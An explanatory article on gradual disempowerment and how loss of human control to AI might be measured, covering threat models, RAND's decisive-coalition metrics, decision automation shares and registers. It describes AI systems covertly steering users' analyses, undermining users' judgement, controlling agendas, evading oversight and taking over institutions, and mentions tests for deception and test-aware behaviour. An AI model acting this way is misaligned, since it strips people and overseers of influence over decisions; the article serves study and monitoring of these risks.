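# International assessment and shared indicators of gradual loss of human control to AI

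## What gradual loss of control means and what would have to be detected

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. A bank lets software settle loan applications. A ministry lets it draft regulations, and a newspaper lets it write the sports results and later most other articles. Each handover may make sense on its own, and people could reverse any one of them, so the worry is about their combined effect. No date would mark the loss as a coup marks a change of government. This is why there is interest in measuring it roughly as economists measure unemployment, with figures that many countries collect in the same way every year and expert panels that explain the figures to governments.

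Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea and argued for it most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They also published a version as a position paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They reason from history and incentives and report no experiment.

### Why societies serve people, and why they might stop

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott or choose one shop over another. They also steer them unintentionally, because the systems need people to run. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, so an economy that ignored what people want would soon have run out of workers and customers. A state needs taxpayers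 and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order. Ideas need people to hold them, so a creed that ruins its believers tends to die out. Kulveit and colleagues think that this unintentional steering is most of what keeps the systems serving people, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

Oil states partly show what happens when a government does not depend on its citizens. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on its citizens than one funded by their taxes. It can act more independently of them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

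AI that competes with people at most kinds of thinking would remove the dependence much more widely. Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI may come to do both. It costs little to copy, works around the clock, and requires no minimum wage or social security contributions. Firms that insist on close human oversight then lose business to firms that don't. Employers and students stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the takeover of those tasks harder to avoid. Most people lose their spending power as wages disappear. The state comes to depend on taxes from AI profits, and it can give machines the policing and clerical work that officials could once refuse to do. Where markets or media already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive content,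 AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between social systems follows power, so voters may fail to rein in companies, and a healthy culture may fail to rein in the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to win favourable policy and public attitudes. Using one system to fix another can also move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on the government's payments, and it no longer needs their taxes. All of this can happen without anyone plotting it, and with each AI system doing exactly what its owner asked.

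Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP drifts towards zero, and people live on dividends or state payments. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural outcome to the situation of many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but who remain marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms in a rich economy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

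Relative disempowerment would be hard to detect from the statistics that governments already watch, because GDP would probably rise, crime might fall and public services might improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent only if people also permanently lack any realistic means of restoring their influence. Indicators would therefore have to track both how much influence people have and whether they could regain what they had lost.

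### Slow loss and sudden loss

Much of the debate about losing control of AI concerns a particular system escaping the people who run it, rather than a gradual loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on active loss of control, which requires an AI system to have the ability to undermine oversight, a propensity to do so, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The report distinguishes this from passive loss of control, in which broad adoption leaves people over-reliant on AI for decisions or other important functions of society.

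Passive loss of control is close to gradual disempowerment, but the terms are not equivalent. Active and passive describe what undermines control, while sudden and gradual describe the pace, and an AI system could in principle actively escape human control over several years. Some writers treat all of these as one kind of loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) places the argument of Kulveit and colleagues close to its own concept of lost control, alongside an account of "disenfranchisement" in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future.

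Developers and outside evaluators look for active loss of control by testing whether a model deceives them or behaves differently once it recognises a test. These tests could miss passive loss, because every model could pass them honestly while the number of loan officers, clerks and editors kept falling. If passive loss shows up anywhere, it is in the records of banks, ministries and newsrooms.

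### Doubts about the threat

The best-known sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though they transformed the world. They object to treating AI as a separate species on its way to superintelligence. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, and expect a slow transition because diffusion depends on how fast people and organisations change. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gave an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool en masse.

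Narayanan and Kapoor have since refined their view of AI as normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, to study how AI changes society and what slows that change. The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that human and organisational change sets the pace. They regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they plan to measure specific benefits and harms. Their position is closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues than the word "normal" suggests. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether institutions will adapt or fail. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026)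 sides with the sceptics on that point, arguing that even artificial general intelligence holds out no promise of a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

Slower diffusion of AI would delay the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe without changing its mechanism, which doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. It is also unclear how slow the diffusion is. Bengio and colleagues cite US surveys in which general-purpose AI caught on faster than the personal computer or the internet had, and the share of US workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. However, those figures measure use, which can involve handing over very little control, as when a worker asks a chatbot to tidy up an email.

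Responding to the hope that institutions will adapt, Jan Kulveit observed in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that specialists in one field tend to assume some other part of society will preserve human control. Yet the falling need for people weakens every part of society at the same time.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, raised a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. Davidson pointed out that if wages vanish, income flows to the owners of capital, who are human. They would still decide what culture to pay for, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of trouble. He therefore found the argument convincing only if AI is misaligned, meaning it does not pursue what people want, or if power collects in the hands of a few people. He guessed that the remaining case, in which AI is technically aligned and all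 humans lose out anyway, is about ten times less likely than either of those. He added that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might even be an improvement.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the point about capital with a historical example. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution went mostly to other people. The example shows that owners can lose their position without anyone taking their property. But because other people gained the wealth, it is closer to Davidson's second scenario than to Kulveit's. The step from "most people lose influence" to "everyone does" is the weakest in the argument. A measurement scheme has to cover both outcomes, so it has to record whose influence is shrinking, since an average of human influence would hide the difference.

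The sociologist Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control contain only feedback that makes matters worse, even though societies notice what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck over AI in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they suppose that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down, and Jedlička finds their treatment of conflict thin. Jedlička also notes that economic indices can help bring about the reality they claim to describe. A published index of human influence might likewise provoke resistance that changes what it measures.

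### Why a time series, and why an international one

Davidson concludes that most of the work can wait, because loss of control would be slow and people will understand the problem better once it begins. That advice holds only if somebody can tell when it begins. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in control may be too subtle to notice before people have ceded authority, and suggests methods that track the same thing over time.

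One good reason to prefer such methods is that many of these systems have no outside reference point, as Kulveit and colleagues admit. No society is known to have the right amount of human influence, so a society can only be compared with its own past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people decide 90% of some class of cases, that their share falls by two percentage points a year, and that a survey measures it to within three points either way. Two surveys a year apart would not detect the fall, since the uncertainty in the difference between them is about 4.2 points. After three years, the fall would be six points, which is large enough to detect. That comparison requires the first survey, which nobody can go back and conduct later. Waiting for proof is therefore a risk, but so is acting without it. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench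 measures that do not work, while delay leaves society exposed.

Detecting a gradual loss of control would require comparable data from more than one country. Rules that keep people in charge cost money, and Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which the strongest economies belong to the countries whose populations have lost the most influence. A cautious country could then report reassuring figures at home while its influence abroad declined. It would also find restraint easier to defend if it could see what its rivals were doing. Jedlička's criticism of the gradual scenarios gives another reason to compare countries. Jedlička faults the scenarios for assuming a uniform rollout, and expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge. Adoption is already uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that over half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and under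 10% in many poorer economies. If countries are going to differ this much, only comparable national figures can settle who is right.

### From a count to a finding

Such a system links indicators, harmonised statistics and international assessments. An indicator is a number, measured repeatedly in the same way, that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. A harmonised statistic is a figure that different countries produce with the same definitions and methods, so analysts can compare and add up the results. An international assessment is a periodic report in which appointed experts review existing research for governments and state how sure they are of each finding.

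One indicator could be the share of claims that a benefits office's software grants or refuses each year without an official looking at the file. A similar office in a neighbouring country might also count claims where the software writes a recommendation and an official signs it. If its figure is higher, the two still can't be compared, because they measure different things. Once both offices adopt one definition, their numbers become a harmonised statistic. An expert panel can then consider that statistic alongside other research, conclude, for example, that people are losing influence over welfare decisions in most of the countries surveyed, and state how confident it is in that conclusion.

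Assessors review evidence and seldom produce it, so they depend on data that others have collected. Bengio and colleagues synthesised existing research, and where nobody had collected data they could only record the gap. The gaps they list include little access to data on how people use AI systems, scarce figures on adoption by occupation, particularly outside the United States, and hardly any long-term evidence on human autonomy. More expert panels would not fill those gaps without new data, and collecting that data requires first deciding what counts as a loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics, but the first of their open research questions is still how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

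## When use of AI becomes loss of human influence

Figures on AI use are fairly easy to collect, but they cannot show whether people are losing influence. If nine in ten officials in each of two planning offices used AI every day, a survey of AI use would give both offices the same score. Yet officials in one office might use it to look up precedents and check their own drafts, while in the other, software drafts every decision and officials sign it.

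AI use can also shift influence towards people who had little of it. Page (2026) argues in *AI and democracy* that easy access to knowledge could help laypeople deal with experts and consumers deal with firms. Citizens could have AI agents compare a politician's statements with the evidence and with the politician's earlier statements, which currently takes time and expertise. Many people seem to want this sort of help. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 47.8% of respondents preferred AI assistance for decisions on spending local taxes, while 28.0% preferred human assistance. Respondents also distinguished AI that replaces human decisions from AI that enhances their own agency. More AI in town halls could therefore be something residents want or something they object to, depending on which of these it does.

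AI use may harm a group even when it benefits every user. MIT describes a model of agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks for its user, in which people get better information but have less reason to learn things themselves. The community's general knowledge then shrinks because it depends on their learning. In the model, moderately accurate AI can be a net benefit, but very accurate AI leaves people worse off. If the model is right, a survey could find that AI has helped every respondent without detecting the harm to the group.

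### Four signs of lost influence

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would be pleased. It recommends reading adoption figures alongside other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given sector. It also suggests signs of lost influence: people can no longer predict what a system will do, can no longer get what they want, report feeling disempowered, or approve AI decisions without really checking them.

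Prediction is the easiest of these to test. A researcher can show people some cases, ask what the system will do with each, and compare their answers with what it does. The post gives the example of an artist, who has power if they can realise a particular vision. Prompting a current image generator is more like choosing among whatever comes out. But people can predict a system without controlling it. A benefits claimant may know that the software refuses anyone with a gap in their work history, and still not get the money. Nor do people always need to predict a system to get what they want from it, since a driver may reach their destination without knowing which route the navigation software will pick. Failure to predict matters most among people who are supposed to supervise the system.

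*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, makes self-report look like a weaker measure of human influence. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis and again at the final recommendation, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen at random without the participants' knowledge. Participants went with the agent's choice on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option. Yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer when asked to justify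 their choices.

The participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. Interviewers can therefore learn a lot by asking people what they decided, but should not rely on them to know who influenced the decision. Researchers can also study people's conversations with AI. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, for cases where Claude undermined users' judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. It found that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. This measures disempowerment more directly than counting users does. However, it covers only individuals' judgement, and a society could lose control of its budget even if everyone in it still thought for themselves.

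To detect rubber-stamping, the post suggests placing known mistakes among real cases and checking whether human overseers flag them (a seeded-error test). A commenter thought this would catch many failures, but mostly expected ones that are easy to specify. An overseer might notice a mistake but keep quiet because of legal liability, or might report it to an organisation that responds too slowly. The test also works only where there are mistakes to plant. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, both options were defensible, so there was no error to catch, yet the agent still settled most of the analysis.

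The remaining sign is whether people can get what they want. Researchers can test this with human uplift studies, randomised trials that compare how people perform with and without AI. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the methodological problems of such studies. The remedies they found include standard libraries of tasks, which would also make results easier to compare between countries. But the researcher usually chooses the task, and success at a few set tasks is weak evidence of what else a person could have achieved. Another commenter on the forum post raised the harder case of Iain Banks's Culture novels, whose human characters live very comfortably but have no real power over the superintelligent Minds. The commenter wondered whether these characters are empowered, or pets, or both.

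### Power as a range of achievable goals

Formal definitions of power are meant to deal with this by measuring what an agent could achieve, whatever its goals. The forum post links to one that Alexander Turner and colleagues developed for studying AI agents. Roughly, it defines the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals it might have.

For example, suppose each possible goal assigns every outcome a random value between 0 and 1. A person who can reach only one outcome gets 0.5 on average, while a person who can choose the best of three gets 0.75. With n outcomes the average is n/(n+1), so a person with 99 to choose from gets 0.99. Someone who is happy with the only available outcome still has little power by this definition, because they couldn't have got a different one if they had wanted it.

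The post objects that an AI could hand you a remote control to the universe without telling you what the buttons do, which would not empower you much. In its example, a person with 99 unlabelled buttons and one press gets 0.5 on average, the same as a person with no choice. The formal definition gives them 0.99, because it assumes they pick the best button. A commenter made a similar point about music, saying that a programming language can in principle produce any sound but does not empower a composer the way a piano does. Measuring power in practice would therefore mean measuring both people's options and how well they understand them.

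Such a figure would be very hard to collect for a whole population, because nobody can list everything citizens might want and check which of it they could get. The definition also describes a single agent, but most of the influence at stake in gradual disempowerment is shared, as when a parliament passes a budget or a board picks a chief executive.

### RAND's model of collective decisions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) is about shared influence. Alvin Moon, a mathematician, and Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, both work at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. They build on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision.

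Their model is about decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision, whatever everyone else wants. In the standard formal definition, a coalition is decisive for option x over option y if the whole group ranks x above y whenever every member of the coalition does. It is decisive outright if this holds for every pair of options. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the concept to the economist Kenneth Arrow. The distinction between one pair and all pairs is useful here because an AI system might decide small grants but have no say in the annual budget.

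A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, which describes who is able to settle decisions;
- the size of the minimal coalitions;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, which shows how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

They argue that these metrics apply to many kinds of decision-making, so analysts could compare domains and notice when the loss of human influence speeds up.

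They describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have decision-making roles. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who belongs to the decisive coalitions. In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the point of irreversibility and suggest monitoring how far away it is. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explained why people might be unable to return from it. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

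A single minimal coalition is not always harmful, however. A five-person committee that acts only by unanimous agreement also has just one minimal coalition, made up of all five members. The single coalition could also be one human dictator, which would be a disaster for everyone else but not a transfer of power to AI. Distance from the end state therefore means little unless we also know the size and composition of the remaining coalition.

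### A worked example

A hypothetical committee shows how the metrics behave. It has five seats and decides by majority, so any three members can settle a decision. There are ten such minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three members out of five. Suppose AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
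| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, the people can still win without an AI vote if all three agree. With three AI seats, they need at least one AI vote to win, while the AI systems can win without them. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, so the shift in influence is visible only in their composition.

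The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, but no all-AI coalition appears until the third. A monitor who watched only for AI systems that could decide alone would therefore see nothing until people could no longer decide alone. It would be better to track the all-human coalitions, which start to disappear with the first AI seat.

The metrics change differently if people lose their seats and nobody replaces them. If the committee shrinks from five people to three, it has three minimal coalitions of two members each. All the members are still human, so composition doesn't change, but the coalitions are smaller and fewer people have a say. This is one reason to have several metrics.

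Counting seats can also understate the influence of AI. If copies of the same model hold both AI seats, they may nearly always vote together. They then need only one of the three people for a majority, while the people can win without them only if all three agree. The table is based on the assumption that each seat votes independently, and an analyst would need voting records to check this.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic governance, the military and critical infrastructure. The exact wording would matter, because requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would allow this committee two AI seats, while requiring at least two people would allow only one.

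### When AI chooses the options

The table does not show agenda control. Suppose that all five committee members are people, and software forwards them ten of a hundred grant applications. All ten of the committee's minimal coalitions are still human. But if all five members would have preferred one of the other ninety applications, they will never get to vote for it. A decisive coalition can impose its preference only among the options it is given. Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three routes, because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded.

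Influence over the criteria can have the same effect. *Questions as cognitive filters* (2025) describes a two-member hiring committee choosing between John and Mary. Alan's criteria favour John, while Betty's give no clear answer. If they judge only by the criterion they share, the reference letter, John gets the job. If they use all the criteria either of them holds, they reach no decision. Software that drew up the scoring sheet could therefore determine the outcome without having a vote on the committee.

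Software could control the result even without leaving anything out, by setting the order of the votes. Suppose two members of the five-seat committee rank three projects A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the committee votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, it chooses C. If it starts with B against C, it chooses A, and if it starts with A against C, it chooses B.

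A better voting rule would not fully solve this. Arrow's condition of "independence of irrelevant alternatives" requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how members rank those two. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) explains that the condition is mainly meant to prevent agenda manipulation. But insisting on it leads to a dictatorship, in which one member alone decides. A group that wants to prevent such manipulation without a dictatorship may have to accept a rule that sometimes overrides a unanimous preference.

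Some evidence suggests that influence over earlier steps matters in practice. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, which way the agent leaned on the final recommendation shifted it by only 17 percentage points, which could be chance. However, the agent's leanings on the four earlier analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Because only the experts voted, a coalition count would have recorded full human control.

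Politics is a less clear-cut case. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, reports that political players and advocacy groups use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters, though only people vote on the initiatives. An advocacy group that knows what it wants and uses AI only to word it keeps its influence. Some of that influence shifts to the AI if the AI suggests what to put on the ballot, even though the ballot paper would look the same.

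### Observing coalitions in real institutions

A statistician could begin with the formal rules. Statutes, company bylaws and lists of delegated powers state who can approve what, and the permissions in an office's software show whether a payment needs a human signature. The statistician could use these to work out the coalitions on paper. A large body has too many to list. For example, a parliament of 101 members that decides by simple majority has about 2 × 10²⁹ minimal coalitions. But if each vote counts equally, a formula gives the shares that are all human, mixed and all AI.

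The coalitions with formal power to decide may differ from those that decide in practice. For example, an official may have the right to reject recommendations but never do so. Past decisions provide limited evidence of which coalitions are decisive, because that depends on what would happen if others disagreed. When everyone agrees, the record does not show whose agreement was necessary. Suppose that officials and software agree in 980 out of 1,000 cases. Only the other 20 show whose view prevails. If the officials prevailed in 15 of those, the true rate at which they prevail in disagreements could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 90%. The 980 agreements are also ambiguous, since some officials may have changed their minds after reading the recommendation.

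Experiments could fill part of this gap. An office could use practice files that each have two defensible answers, randomly vary which one the software recommends, and measure how often the final decision matches the recommendation. It could also test for agenda control by returning a random sample of rejected options to the shortlist without telling the committee which ones they were. If the committee chose them about as often as the others, the software would have been removing options that people wanted. This test would not work for an AI system that writes the options itself, because there would be no rejected options to sample.

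A measure that combines institutions has to weight them by the importance of their decisions. A committee that awards small grants and a cabinet that can declare war both have decisive coalitions, but an unweighted average of the two would be meaningless. Countries would have to agree on the weights, and on which institutions to include, before they could compare results.

RAND's own plans start with the AI models. In the interview, Boudreaux said the team is developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. He compared them to existing checks for cyberattack and biological risks. The comparison is imperfect because the same model can be harmless in one office and decisive in another. An audit would have to test a model in particular decision-making settings, and its results would apply only to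 institutions with similar settings.

Boudreaux also named simpler trends to watch: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. These trends reveal less about influence than a full map of coalitions would, but offices could track them using ordinary records. The easiest coalition to observe has a single member, software that decides a case without a person.

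## Counting the decisions that AI makes

The decision automation share is the fraction of a defined set of decisions that takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. If a benefits office settles 1,000 claims in a month, and its software grants or refuses 300 of them before an official opens the file, the share is 30%. Defining the set of decisions is much harder than calculating the share, and two careful statisticians could get very different results for the same office.

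### What counts as one decision

The share of decisions that software makes depends on which steps count as decisions. Suppose software checks a claimant's identity, verifies the address, scores the risk of fraud and calculates the payment, and an official then grants or refuses the claim. Software's share is 80% if all five steps count as decisions, but 0% if only the last one does.

AI agents widen the gap because they take so many small steps. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents for August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). If a user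 made two planning decisions in a session and Claude made 38 execution decisions, Claude's share would be 95% of all decisions but 0% of planning decisions.

One workable rule is to count a decision when it changes something for someone, such as when a claimant gets money, a payment stops or a post disappears. This keeps the count manageable, but earlier steps can still shape the outcome, as they did in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues. An office would therefore need to record separately which preparatory steps it leaves to software.

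The definition also covers software too simple to count as AI. A program that refuses every claimant whose income is above a limit decides without an official, but legislators chose the limit. If the office replaces the program with a trained model that estimates each claimant's need, the share of decisions made without an official stays at 100%, even though no person chose the new criterion. Recording whether people wrote the rule or a model learned it would show this change.

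### Which decisions belong in the denominator

Automation creates decisions that nobody made before. Suppose a shop manager sets a product's price once a week, or 52 times a year, and then installs software that adjusts it every hour. The software adds 8,760 decisions a year, so its share of pricing decisions rises from 0% to 99.4%, even though the manager still makes the same 52.

Statisticians measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. They could count AI decisions in a similar way, using a fixed basket of decision types such as loan applications, asylum claims and school admissions. This would keep very frequent decisions, such as hourly price changes, from dominating the count. Statisticians would have to revise the basket from time to time as institutions changed, and count both the old and new versions for at least one year to distinguish changes in society from changes in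 the basket.

### A million permits and a hundred children

Even a good basket contains decisions of very unequal importance. A hypothetical city renews a million parking permits a year and decides in 100 cases whether to take a child into care. In the first year, software handles all the permits and social workers decide all the care cases, so software's unweighted share of decisions is 99.99%. In the second year, software decides the care cases too, and its share rises to 100%, a change that readers could easily mistake for rounding.

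If the city also had clerks handle 1,000 of the permits in the second year, AI's share of decisions would fall to 99.90%, even though people stopped deciding which children to take into care that same year.

Weighting the decisions by their stakes helps, but then the result depends heavily on the weights:

| Weight of one care decision, in permits | Share in year 1 | Share in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
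| 1 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 100% |

No measurement can determine how many parking permit decisions should count as much as one decision about a child's care. It is safer to publish AI's share of decisions separately for each class. In this example, the share is 100% for permits in both years and rises from 0% to 100% for care cases. This requires agreement only on which decisions are grave, which is easier than agreeing on how grave each one is. The EU's AI Act already lists high-risk uses, including decisions about public benefits, credit and hiring, and that list could serve as a first draft.

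Stakes also affect how to collect the data. About nine in ten random samples of 1,000 decisions from this city would contain no care cases. Auditors would need to sample the high-stakes decisions separately or read all of them.

### From advice to action without review

The definition draws a sharp line between decisions with and without a person, but in practice there are several grades between the two:

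| Grade | What happens in an individual case | Counts towards the share? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person decides without AI | No |
| 1 | AI supplies information, and a person decides | No |
| 2 | AI recommends an outcome, and a person accepts or rejects it | No |
| 3 | AI's decision takes effect unless a person steps in | Yes, if nobody steps in |
| 4 | AI decides, and people check some cases afterwards | Yes |
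| 5 | AI decides, and nobody checks | Yes |

The difference between grades 2 and 3 can be very small. If an official approves each recommendation within seconds, the office stays at grade 2 and its share stays at 0%. EU data protection law may encourage this. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, so offices have a reason to keep an official's signature even if nobody reads the file.

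Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of how far Claude carries out the company's AI research and development. It shows how much such a count depends on the level of AI involvement chosen as the threshold. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then graded each kind on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely on its own). At AL4, called "AI-led", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

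In August 2026, none of the work was at AL5, about 26% was AI-led, and more than 90% was at least a collaboration with AI. A single figure for automation at Anthropic could therefore be 0%, 26% or over 90%, depending on which grades it counted. The AI-led share had been below 1% in February, so a series that counted only full autonomy would have missed this rapid rise. Publishing the share at every grade avoids the problem and takes almost no extra work.

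The index has weaknesses that a public statistic would have to avoid. Claude is both the subject and the judge. The index also weights tasks by human working time, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, and time is a poor guide to stakes. The decision to launch a large training run may take only one meeting, so it could count for less than a week spent repairing a data pipeline.

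### Platforms, banks and government registers

The largest public count of individual decisions comes from content moderation. Since September 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required large online platforms to send the European Commission a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. The Commission publishes the statements in its Transparency Database. Each statement records whether automated means detected the content and whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated, which is a short version of the grades above. It also gives the type of restriction and the grounds for it, so analysts can separate a deleted comment from a suspended account.

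Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found substantial differences in how the platforms moderated, and many inconsistencies between the records and the platforms' own transparency reports, most of them at X. Platforms fill in the automation fields themselves, so part of any difference between two platforms may come from how their staff interpret the form.

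The database also leaves out every decision to leave a post up, and those decisions matter too for people worried about who shapes public debate. Suppose software screens a million posts, removes 900 and sends 100 to a human moderator, who removes them all. The database would contain 1,000 decisions, 90% of them automated. But software alone would have decided what happened to 999,900 posts, or 99.99%.

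In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, surveyed firms about their use of AI. Of the AI use cases reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms rated 16% of their use cases as highly material to the business. The survey covers both the degree of automation and the stakes, which few other sources do.

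However, the survey counts use cases, so a filter that blocks suspicious payments all day counts the same as a tool that one team uses once a week. If two of 100 use cases were fully autonomous and made a million decisions each, while the other 98 made 1,000 each, the fully autonomous ones would be 2% of the use cases but make 95% of the decisions. The real share of decisions could be much higher or lower. To calculate a decision automation share from the survey, the regulators would need to ask for one more number, the annual volume of decisions in each use case.

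Governments have begun to list their own algorithms in public registers. The UK's template has fields for how often departments use a tool and what part people play in its decisions, which are the facts needed for a count, but departments have been slow to fill it in. Although publication became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee reported that the register held only 33 records in January 2025.

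In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, only about 5% of which were in the national algorithm register. With coverage that low, changes in the number of entries can't show whether AI use is growing. Raising coverage from 5% to 50% would increase the number of entries tenfold even if no new systems went into use. A register becomes a usable source once someone independently checks its coverage, as the Court did, and repeats the check with every new count.

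### AI companies as a test sector

AI companies are a good place to try out such measurements. They hand work to AI earlier than most organisations, and much of that work leaves a digital record. The decisions made in these companies also determine which systems the rest of society will use.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. Most of the team is at GovAI, which researches AI governance. The paper starts from the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more work, or widen it by producing more work than they can check. Three of the metrics relate most directly to whether people or AI make the decisions.

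The first is a survey about AI use in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model. Staff would tick what AI did in each case: generate the initial options, analyse data, draft the memo, flag risks, or make a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. The question about initial options would measure some of AI's influence over which options people consider, which a count of votes does not measure. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the survey to the forms that staff already complete when they approve major decisions.

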